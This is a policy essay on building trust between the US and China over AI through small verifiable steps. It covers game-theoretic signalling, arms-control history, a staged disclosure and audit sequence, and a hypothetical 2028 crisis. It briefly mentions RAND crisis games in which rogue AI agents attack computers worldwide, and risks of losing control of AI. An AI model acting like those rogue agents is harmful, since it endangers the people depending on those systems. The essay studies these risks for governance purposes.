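The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed such a series in the early 1960s and named his method Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. He thought the way each side responds to the other's moves in an arms race could also work in reverse. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports him telling a disarmament group that the pattern of build-up offered hope because the great powers were already geared to respond to each other.

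1. A government announces that it wants to reduce hostility and says what it will do.
2. It does so, in a way the rival can easily check.
3. It invites the rival to respond in kind.
4. It continues for a while even if the rival does nothing, and takes bigger risks only as the rival responds.

Each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country taking it, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. War on the Rocks, a website on security policy, adds that mistrust is hard to overcome, so the government that goes first has to persist through many setbacks.

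President Kennedy's speech of 10 June 1963 is the standard example. He said the United States was stopping nuclear tests in the atmosphere and would not resume them unless another country did. According to The Diplomat (2014), Soviet newspapers printed the whole speech, Moscow stopped jamming a broadcast of it, and Khrushchev matched the initiative. The two governments agreed on their emergency link ten days after the speech and signed the partial test ban within eight weeks.

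In 1985 Gorbachev halted all Soviet nuclear tests, and the United States did not reciprocate for years. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) compares this halt with President Bush's cuts to nuclear forces in 1991. Gorbachev wrote privately to Reagan in June and announced the halt publicly in July. American officials believed that the Soviet Union had just finished a round of testing, so they saw the halt as propaganda that required no sacrifice from Moscow. Bush sent an envoy to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before announcing the cuts on television. Gorbachev responded with cuts of his own within seven days.

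The size of the sacrifice can't explain the difference on its own. Kennedy also gave up little, because the United States had finished a long series of atmospheric tests the previous November. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, whereas in 1985 Reagan's officials barely knew Gorbachev. By 1991 Bush had dealt with him for six years. Bidgood and Revill conclude that a fair amount of trust must already exist for a rival to read such a gesture correctly, which is a problem for a method intended to create trust. They also found that both countries had finished modernising their strategic forces by 1991, while in 1985 the United States was still developing new weapons. The AI race looks much more like 1985 in this respect.

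### How much a gesture has to cost

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd models how a state can reassure another by taking a risk that an untrustworthy state would be less willing to take. Yoder and Haynes restate a later version of his model with simple payoffs in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020). In their version, an honest state would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than take advantage of it, and an exploiter prefers the opposite.

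| | Honest state cooperates | Honest state defects | Exploiter cooperates | Exploiter defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Other state cooperates** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Other state defects** | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The two states play two rounds. The first is a gesture, and its payoffs are all multiplied by α, so α = 0.2 means that a fifth as much is at stake as in the second round. The second is for full stakes, such as opening data centres to each other's auditors. Each state thinks the other is honest with probability *t*. The gesture works as a test only if honest states are willing to make it and exploiters are not. A state that makes it then gets its partner's trust in the second round, and one that doesn't gets nothing.

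An exploiter that fakes the gesture loses α in the first round whatever its partner does. It gets α instead of 2α from a cooperative partner, and −α instead of 0 from one that defects. In return, it has a chance *t* of meeting an honest partner and taking 2 from it in the second round. Faking does not pay if

α ≥ 2*t*.

An honest state gains α from the gesture if its partner is honest too, and loses α otherwise. When *t* is below a half, it expects to lose α(1 − 2*t*). It also has a chance *t* of earning 2 from cooperation in the second round, so the gesture is worth making if

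α(1 − 2*t*) ≤ 2*t*.

When *t* is one third, α has to lie between 0.67 and 2.

| Size of gesture (α) | Cost to an exploiter | Expected cost to an honest state | Expected gain later, for either | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.67 | Exploiters have good reason to copy it, so it proves little |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | Only honest states make it |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.67 | Nobody makes it |

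The top row includes a Chinese company publishing scores for a model already on sale. A government that planned to race ahead in secret would allow this as readily as one that didn't, so Washington learns almost nothing about Beijing's intentions. The 1972 biological weapons convention had the same weakness because it had no inspections. A government planning to cheat gave up very little by signing, and the Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its programme. Opening a data centre to auditors would tell Washington more, because a government with a secret training run there would have to stop or move it.

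Kydd's model concerns intentions, however, and many of the disclosures Kreps wants concern capabilities. If American officials can trust the reading on a power meter, they learn how much electricity a Chinese site uses, whatever Beijing's motive for installing the meter. A disclosure that requires little sacrifice can therefore correct a mistaken belief about a rival's strength if someone can verify it, but without verification it is worth very little.

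The model also shows why a series of steps might achieve what one step cannot. If *t* is only 0.1, the gesture has to lie between 0.2 and 0.25, a range so narrow that a government would hit it only by luck. But suppose a small gesture is an imperfect test that honest states are twice as likely as exploiters to pass. By Bayes' rule, one such gesture raises *t* from 0.1 to 0.18, and a second raises it to 0.31. The next gesture can then be anywhere from 0.62 to 1.6, a much wider range. The steps should therefore grow, because a gesture of the original size is now too small to prove anything.

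This goes beyond the model, which has only two rounds. A patient exploiter could pass every small test and then cheat on the large one, so an honest government also has to be able to survive cheating by the other side at any step.

### What happened when people played the game

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, mostly undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. As Kydd predicted, honest players made fewer than 60% of the cheapest gestures and nearly 85% of the most expensive ones, and pairs of honest players cooperated most after medium-sized gestures.

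But the players cooperated much less than they should have. Across all levels of trust, honest pairs cooperated in the second round just over 40% of the time at best. When each player had a one-in-three chance of being honest, honest pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time, even after well-sized gestures. Some players lost money because they were too pessimistic about partners who had just cooperated with them. Officials may reason more carefully than students, but they have more to lose, and nobody tells them the odds that a rival is honest.

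In real rivalries, power shifts, a difficulty the experiment left out. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that a rising state has a strong reason to cooperate while it is still weak, whatever it intends to do later, so its good behaviour now is poor evidence about the future. American officials could easily apply this argument to China. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores, against about 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Chinese officials could apply the same argument to the United States just as easily if they expected an American laboratory to automate its research first.

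Rewarding every gesture can also backfire. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* describes a tension between getting a rival to cooperate now and learning whether to trust it later. A government that rewards each disclosure will get more of them, but some will come from a rival that only wants the reward. If Washington relaxed chip controls every time Beijing reported an incident, it would learn little from the reports about whether Beijing wanted to avoid a crisis.

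### Nearly fifty years of warnings about military exercises

The best historical test is a series of agreements in which European states, the United States and Canada warned each other about military exercises. A large exercise can look like preparation for an invasion, or hide a real one, much as a large AI training run can look like a bid for dominance.

| | Helsinki Final Act (1975) | Stockholm Document (1986) | Vienna Document (1992 version) |
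|---|---|---|---|
| **Exercises that require notice** | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | At least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| **Notice period** | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| **Foreign observers** | If the host chooses to invite them | Compulsory for larger exercises | Compulsory for larger exercises |
| **Inspections** | None | Up to three a year in each country, with no right of refusal | The same, plus visits to check the forces each state has declared |

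The Helsinki measures were voluntary, and the Soviet Union broke them in September 1981, during the crisis over the Solidarity movement. It held a huge exercise close to Poland and left required details out of its notice. But the measures still gave diplomats a starting point that they could strengthen.

The *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986), adopted by the 35 states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), did that in detail. Any state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection. The host had to reply within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request, and it could not delay them by disputing the reasons for it. The inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect on the ground or from the air. The host could close sensitive military sites to them, which eased the transparency-security trade-off, but it had to keep those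 areas as small as possible. States also had to publish a calendar each November of the next year's exercises. They could hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops only if it was on that calendar, and one with more than 75,000 only if they had also announced it a year before the calendar was due.

A contemporary article, *Accord at Stockholm*, concluded that no state could now mass forces without having to account for them promptly, which reduced the remote but serious risk of a surprise attack. The Soviet Union also set a precedent at Stockholm by accepting inspections on its own territory that it could not refuse. American inspectors watched an exercise near Minsk in August 1987. That December, Gorbachev signed the missile treaty that put a sensor at the factory gate.

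The later record is much worse. The Stockholm Document waived the 42 days' notice for exercises held without warning to the troops involved, and the Vienna Document kept this exemption. In February 2014, Russia ordered an unannounced exercise of about 150,000 troops the day before its forces began seizing Crimea. For a major exercise in 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, just under the 13,000 that would have required them to invite observers. Early in 2022, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the forces on its border, but Russia invaded without answering.

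Other agreements decayed too. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The United States left it in November 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights, and Russia left a year later. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

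### Whether transparency came first

Most of this history suggests that transparency followed good relations. The two sides agreed on the Helsinki measures during a thaw, and on the Vienna Document after the Berlin Wall had fallen. The Stockholm talks opened in January 1984, when relations were very bad. On the eve of the talks, Reagan said in a speech that Lundin quotes that he wanted a "constructive and realistic working relationship" with Moscow. The talks produced an agreement only after Gorbachev had come to power. The inspections collapsed when relations broke down again.

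Transparency may still have had some effect of its own. When Gorbachev took office, the Stockholm negotiators had been at work for more than a year and were still far from an agreement, but he could build on their talks. His halt to nuclear testing failed at first, but it also led to renewed talks and eventually to the joint experiment in detecting underground explosions that Brundage admires. Bidgood and Revill found a similar delay between first steps and results in other cases. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the convention banning them followed two and a half years later.

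Small steps therefore seem unlikely to turn a hostile relationship into a friendly one, but they can prepare forms, offices and trained people for a time when leaders want to use them. That time may be now for the AI dialogue, since Trump and Xi have met repeatedly this year. However, Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* cautions that volatile trade policy will affect whatever the two countries try.

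### Eleven years, or one

Eleven years passed between the Helsinki and Stockholm agreements, and the Stockholm talks alone took 32 months. AI may leave much less time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate by the research group METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI's own contribution.

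That forecast has changed a lot in less than three months. Previously, even the most bullish forecaster gave only a 50% chance of automated researchers before 2029. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. One of the group's simpler methods still gives mid-2028. Kreps's estimate of 2040 to 2055 dates from 2025 and is for a different milestone, general AI, but it shows how far apart serious forecasts have been.

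| If the critical period comes in | Time from December 2026 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | About a year or less | Less than half the length of the Stockholm talks |
| Mid-2028 | About 18 months | About half the length of the Stockholm talks |
| 2040 | About 13 years | Slightly longer than Helsinki to Stockholm |

The diplomatic process may move more slowly than the technology. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects the US-China process to take at least one to two years. It finds that neither government has a body with both the expertise to test frontier models and the authority to make decisions about them. CAISI, which tests models for the US, relies on voluntary agreements with developers, and China has no evaluator with clear authority. The US Treasury leads the American side with a small staff.

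But governments have moved faster than this. Kennedy's initiative produced a treaty in eight weeks, and Gorbachev answered Bush in seven days. Since nobody knows which forecast is right, each step has to be useful even if the next one never happens, and preparations that take a long time should begin at once.

### A sequence for the United States and China

Some experts China Daily covered in October favour starting small. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, proposed "selective sharing" about incidents, beginning with public information and gradually adding to it. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought arms control was the wrong framework for now, partly because negotiators lack the data for it.

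The sequence below starts there and ends with an audit. Negotiators could change the proposed deadlines and numbers, but they should agree on some before they begin. Otherwise each side will decide for itself whether the other has passed.

| Step | Condition for moving on | Sign of cheating | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Test messages and invented emergencies**, from January 2027 | Each side answers three unannounced messages in a row within an hour | None, as there is nothing to lie about. Repeated silence shows neglect or a political decision. | Keep sending messages every month, and use embassies for real emergencies |
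| **2. Notices of real incidents** | Each side has sent a notice that the other's engineers could confirm, or six months have passed with no serious incident | The rival discovers a serious incident that the other side knew about and did not report | Continue the test messages, and treat later notices as claims without evidence |
| **3. Pass-or-fail test results** for each developer's best model, every three months | Two rounds in which a tester both sides accept gets the same results | A developer releases a much stronger model that already existed on the test date | Each side tests the other's public models by itself |
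| **4. Notice of very large training runs**, with chip totals by region | Two reports that fit satellite images and sales records | A large, unexplained power load, or many runs just below the threshold | Rely on satellites and sales records, and continue the tests |
| **5. A trial audit** of one commercial data centre in each country | 300 random checks with no unexplained mismatch, and no evidence of spying | Missing records, refused samples, or power use that the declared work can't explain | Stop the visits, but keep the sealed records for a later audit |

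After a successful trial, the two governments could allow audits of other sites at short notice, up to a yearly limit like Stockholm's. Developers should start sealing their records in January 2027, alongside the test messages, because records can't be sealed retroactively.

In Kydd's terms, an exploiter loses nothing by taking the first step. It shows that the line works, and neither government should read more into it. An attacker that sent a notice with a full list of compromised machines would lose its access to them, the tests would require a developer to show a model it might prefer to hide, and an audit would risk exposing a secret training run. An exploiter stands to lose more with each step, roughly in that order, but an honest government also gives away more.

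The third step could begin with biological weapons instead of hacking. Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest early subject because neither government wants these capabilities to spread, whereas cyber attacks are a sensitive subject because of Chinese hacking of American infrastructure. Since the test questions are dangerous to share, the two sides might first compare the safeguards that stop models from answering them, and compare the models' scores later.

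The fourth step can borrow from Europe's rules on notice of military exercises, but an AI threshold may have to fall much faster than Europe's did. Stockholm's 42 days' notice, applied to a 90-day training run, would give a rival more than four months before the model was finished. European states took 17 years to cut their threshold from 25,000 troops to 9,000, a factor of nearly three. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, an AI threshold would have to fall that far every year. The two governments should write the reduction into the agreement so that they don't have to renegotiate it each time. They should also count related runs together, so that a developer can't avoid giving notice by splitting one run into several, and require notice within a day when an unplanned run passes the threshold.

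Either country could begin alone, as Osgood recommended. Washington might tell Beijing privately, before any announcement, that it will report American incidents for a year whether or not China does the same. It makes sense to keep sending notices without a response, because they give away little. Two unanswered rounds would be a reasonable limit for sharing test results, and neither side should open a data centre unless the other does.

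The two governments should not use the conditions as an excuse for delay. If the AI Futures Project is right, waiting for two rounds of tests before discussing training runs could use up most of the time available. Negotiators could instead draft all five steps at once and start each as soon as its condition is met. Even then, the two governments may complete only the first three steps in time. The device for recording a data centre's traffic does not exist yet, so an audit in 2027 would have to rely on cruder methods.

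When a step fails, the two sides should return to the previous step rather than abandon the whole series. They might allow ten days for an explanation, during which all the earlier steps continue. Russia did something similar when it suspended New START in 2023 but said it would still notify the United States of long-range missile launches under a simpler 1988 agreement. It also offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. In March 2026 the analyst Dmitry Stefanovich, in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, thought Russia was still doing so to some extent. By then American inspectors had not visited a Russian missile base for six years, so the United States had to judge Russia's compliance from satellites and other intelligence.

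## Whether small steps are enough

Completing all five steps would give Washington and Beijing better evidence about each other, but it would not require either to stop or slow anything. A hypothetical crisis can help show whether that evidence would arrive in time and whether it would address what leaders were worried about.

### A month of suspicion

Suppose it is April 2028 and every step is working. A source inside an American laboratory tells Chinese intelligence that AI systems now choose, run and judge the laboratory's experiments, and that its researchers mostly read summaries. The laboratory's largest site has also begun to use more electricity. If the source is right, this is the automated research that Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter by threatening sabotage.

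Beijing is more likely than Washington to face such an alarm first, because American developers are ahead and openly say they want to automate their work. OpenAI's target for a "true automated researcher" is March 2028, according to a 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank.

| | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 30 | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident channel** | An American duty officer answers within an hour and reports no incident | Washington writes that AI runs most experiments but people approve the large ones | Washington has answered two rounds of questions | Whether the answers are true |
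| **Test results** | The last round is six weeks old | A repeat of the hacking test gives the same result | The next regular round shows a small rise | Whether the laboratory submitted its best model, and how good it is at research |
| **Compute count** | The laboratory has announced no very large run | Satellite images fit the declared chips | Sales records show that new, declared chips explain the extra power | What the chips are working on |
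| **Audit** | Nothing yet, though the sealed records exist | Inspectors have arrived and chosen 300 records | All 300 match | Who chose the experiments, and whether there are undeclared sites |

The channel is for warnings of accidents, and a laboratory's deliberate automation of its research is not an accident, so the duty officer could truthfully report no incident even if the source was right. Asking would also hurt Beijing, because a precise question would reveal to the Americans that it has a source in the laboratory.

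The tests measure hacking, which is weak evidence of who directs a laboratory's research. Even Western experts with much better access disagree about how much automation has sped up AI progress. IFP reports that Anthropic's recent Mythos models are on a new, higher trend in the company's own benchmarks, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

Automated research might consist of thousands of small experiments, none large enough to require notice. Heavy use of chips for research would not look suspicious either, because, according to IFP, leading companies already use more of their computing power to develop new models than to serve customers.

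The audit can show that the declared programs did the declared work, but not whether a person or an AI system requested that work. Inspectors would learn more by interviewing staff, or by asking how much computing power the laboratory uses to run its own models as researchers. That figure should rise steeply if AI has taken over the research.

Even when the alarm is false, the strongest evidence against it comes last. Suppose Chinese leaders initially see a 40% chance that the source is right and, as in the earlier example, would attack if they put the probability above 20%. By Bayes' rule, an American denial lowers it only to 39%, because they would expect a denial 95% of the time if the source was wrong and 90% of the time if it was right. They would expect the first week's evidence 80% of the time from an ordinary laboratory and 50% of the time from an automated one, so it lowers the probability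 to 28%. They would expect a clean audit 90% of the time from an ordinary laboratory and 30% of the time from an automated one, so it lowers the probability to 12%. Since the probability stays above 20% until the audit, they would have to hold back for a month before the evidence justified it.

A government that took the alarm seriously would find it hard to wait. At the tenfold speed that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, 30 days of automated research would equal about ten months of ordinary progress, which is longer than the entire American lead over China that IFP estimates at about eight months.

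If the source is right, the steps could make matters worse. Honest answers and staff interviews would confirm Beijing's fears, even though the laboratory had broken no agreement. Beijing would then face the commitment problem with better information but no specific demand to make.

### What players have done in crisis games

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions in which RAND simulated a similar crisis, with people playing the US president's senior security advisers. Players first learned that China had decided on a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then said it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked for government support.

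The players had to judge whether these technical claims were true, and a good disclosure could have helped. But their advice also depended on what they thought AGI would do for its owner, and a chip count would not have settled their disagreement about that. Those who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in exchange for an understanding with China.

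A mathematical model in Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, supports the same conclusion. Rivals in the race mostly end up sabotaging each other, but cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that both sides share, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its makers intend. Incident notices may therefore do more for stability than figures about relative strength, because they give both governments evidence of a common danger.

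The RAND sessions belong to a larger series. Girven, also at RAND, counts 52 two-hour sessions on nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 people a session. In another scenario, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four times, rogue AI agents attack computers around the world. The players most urgently needed to find out who or what was responsible, and a prompt notice from another government could have helped them.

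Games that include both sides of the race are less encouraging. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games about an AI race between the United States and China, played over four years. Losing players often turned to force, agreements were hard to reach, and deception was common. These are the impressions of the people who ran the games, who did not set out to measure the effect of any one policy.

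None of these exercises compared players who had verified disclosures with players who had none, so they can't show whether small steps would have prevented an attack. The design of *Human vs. Machine* (2024) could be adapted to test this. The study, which compared human players with language models, put 214 people with academic, military, intelligence or government backgrounds into 48 teams that advised an American president during a crisis near Taiwan. After a new AI weapon failed to work as intended, the organisers randomly assigned each team a China that either escalated or maintained the status quo. Researchers could instead randomly give half the teams a clean audit and count how many in each half recommended sabotage.

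### Seeing the research itself

In the invented crisis, Beijing never learned who was directing the research. Under Plan A, a proposal the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, Chinese scientists could check this for themselves. The project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation in the form of a story, in which superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040.

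The essayist Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips. They would also trace the existing chips, 98.5% of which the project thinks they could find, and move them to licensed data centres that each side's auditors could inspect. The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to prepare. Developers would have to open their research to everyone. They could keep improving their models up to a ceiling that both governments would raise together, until a pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most gifted people.

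This would expose an automated laboratory quickly, but it would also share the laboratory's discoveries with anyone who had hidden chips. If China has 1.1 million advanced chips and hides 1.5% of them, about 16,500 are hidden. If these match the H100s in the earlier example, they would need about 18 months for the training run that 100,000 chips finished in 90 days. If better methods cut the computing needed to a third, they would need six months. Alexander reports the project's estimate that a hidden effort would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. He also accepts that deals of this kind become impossible once a university's computers can train a dangerous model.

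A commenter on the project's announcement wanted to limit advanced research to scientists with security clearance, with Chinese officials always present in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another replied that both governments would then know about any very efficient method and could use it in secret. The project answered that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and that Plan A already tries to slow the discovery of better methods. Either approach therefore leaves some group able to cheat, whether anyone with hidden chips if research stays open or the two governments if it is restricted.

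*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also argues that the plan is only half of a deal, because it explains in detail how to make the use of computing power visible but includes no procedure for making decisions. In April 2028, Beijing could have read the laboratory's experiments on the first day and then spent the month arguing with Washington about whether they should continue.

In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put the chance that governments would adopt the plan at 5–20%, and the risk of catastrophe at about 15% even if they did. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he still prefers the plan to the present race, in which he thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI.

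### A limit to invoke

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants development to stop. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, rests on the view that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, and that governments should prevent it until somebody does, perhaps for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the limit is below what was used for some older models.

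Under this treaty, the laboratory in the hypothetical crisis would be breaking a rule, and Beijing could demand that it stop. A halt would also limit how much strength the rising state gains, which was Fearon's remedy for the commitment problem.

The limit would be very hard to enforce. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days. Satellites could easily miss a site that small, so MIRI wants governments to gather the chips into monitored data centres first. A fixed limit would also weaken quickly as training became more efficient. IFP thinks efficiency may be growing at least tenfold each year, and at that rate, within two years a run at the limit would match a 10²⁶-operation run today. The ban on research is meant to prevent these gains, but research needs even fewer chips.

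If sanctions and other pressure failed, members of the treaty would disrupt the offender's project. This would again be sabotage, and it would again raise the question of how sure a government has to be before it acts. MIRI acknowledges that under the treaty the world would lose some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could leak secrets. It adds that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

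IFP proposes a limit that governments would prepare now and use only if they had to. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development. IFP found the term vague and suggested a definition, under which experts would specify which kinds of automated research are dangerous, and at what level. A company that passed that level would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety work or to deploying existing AI more widely.

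One of IFP's 23 recommendations is that companies publish information about how far they have automated their research, which would fill the largest gap in the hypothetical crisis. Others would create a consortium of government and industry to build a fully verifiable data centre. IFP would use the US-China dialogue to discuss which verification technologies each side would accept, and whether the two countries or a third party should do the auditing. It would also have the two countries draw up common guidelines for managing the risks of automated research. There is some precedent for this, since companies from both countries signed safety commitments in Seoul in 2024.

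IFP also wants to extend the American lead. It estimates that tighter chip controls could raise American computing power from about ten times China's to well over a hundred times. In the best case, these controls and other measures could extend the lead in models to more than two years. IFP argues that a longer lead would give the United States time to manage the risks and more leverage in talks. But Beijing would see it as the kind of growing strength that no American promise could make safe, and tighter controls would give China more reason to hide its chips. IFP's two aims therefore conflict, at least until the two governments agree on what the lead is for.

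### Surviving a wrong guess

Mazarr's strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, aims to make it less dangerous for a government to be wrong about its rival. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would improve its intelligence on the other and invest enough in AI to avoid falling far behind. Above all, they would prepare their societies and armed forces to withstand AI-related attacks and accidents. As in the Cold War, an attacker should expect retaliation, whatever its AI can do.

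Resilience works even if every disclosure is false or late. If Beijing was confident in April 2028 that no American breakthrough could disarm it, it could safely wait for the audit. Frelinger and Mueller recommend much the same approach, along with ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear.

Some of these protections would interfere with disclosure, however. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry so that nobody can destroy it in one strike, but this would also make its chips much harder to count. Governments that want both resilience and chip totals should focus on hardened sites, spare capacity and better cyber defence, which don't require hiding anything.

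A dishonest government could promise not to attack without giving anything up, and Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not be enough. His strategy also depends on gradual progress, which Chinese leaders would doubt if they believed the source in the laboratory.

### Talks without conditions

In the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) ask for less than Kreps does. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models, reduce risks and keep AI systems contained. Neither side would make its own precautions depend on the other's. Red lines and restrictions on releasing models might come later, once these meetings had restored a minimum of trust.

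MacCarthy and Schonander see the 2024 US-China statement on nuclear weapons as a model. Each government had its own reasons for keeping people in charge of nuclear decisions, and the two negotiated only when and how to say so. An exchange on these terms is harder to stop than a series of conditional steps, which either government can halt by failing to meet a condition. MacCarthy and Schonander would also protect the talks by keeping chip controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models off the agenda.

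Citing the 2024 Geneva meeting, they also advise both governments to send senior officials to talks together with people who understand the technology. In Geneva, the United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

By April 2028, such an exchange would have given Chinese officials American colleagues they could call, and perhaps a shared understanding of what automated research looks like. Both would help prevent a hasty decision. But Beijing's only evidence about the laboratory would be what those colleagues chose to say, and with suspicion at 40%, that would probably not be enough.

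### Whether small steps give cover to a race

People who want AI development to stop object that monitoring a race can make it look safe. In reply to Plan A, the commenter who wanted research behind security clearances described a world where the public and governments watch the laboratories closely and protest at what they dislike. "It does almost nothing to reduce my fear of the labs," the commenter wrote. Kreps's steps are even more open to this criticism because they reveal much less than Plan A and set no limit on AI development. A government could cite its hotline and published test scores as proof of responsibility while its companies trained ever larger models.

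The partial test ban of 1963 gives this charge some support. It ended American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, which removed much of the public's fear of fallout. Both superpowers kept testing underground for more than 25 years, and they did not carry out their Joint Verification Experiment until 1988.

The reply is that any larger agreement would need the same parts. Plan A depends on finding chips and auditing data centres. MIRI's treaty has a version that builds on present arrangements in stages. Alexander cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what follows. Nobody could design a trusted recording device, train inspectors and agree on their rights during the hypothetical 30-day crisis.

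Each argument is right about some of the steps. A general statement about human control, or a score for a model already on sale, would do very little to support a later agreement. Sealed records, a staffed duty office and a data centre that both sides have inspected would be useful under Plan A, MIRI's treaty or IFP's pacing. They also cost money, so spending is a fair test of whether a government intends to go further. IFP asks for at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the American testing body, and quotes a RAND estimate of $37–50 million for a proof-of-concept secure data centre. If the two governments keep announcing dialogues but will not pay for work on that scale, critics will have good reason to call the steps a cover.

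The governments could also say in advance what would make them move from disclosure to limits. They might agree to discuss a temporary pause if a laboratory let AI systems approve large experiments without a person's consent. Such an agreement would not bind either government to pause. But with it in place in April 2028, Beijing would know to ask on the first day whether a laboratory had done this and, if so, to request talks about a pause.
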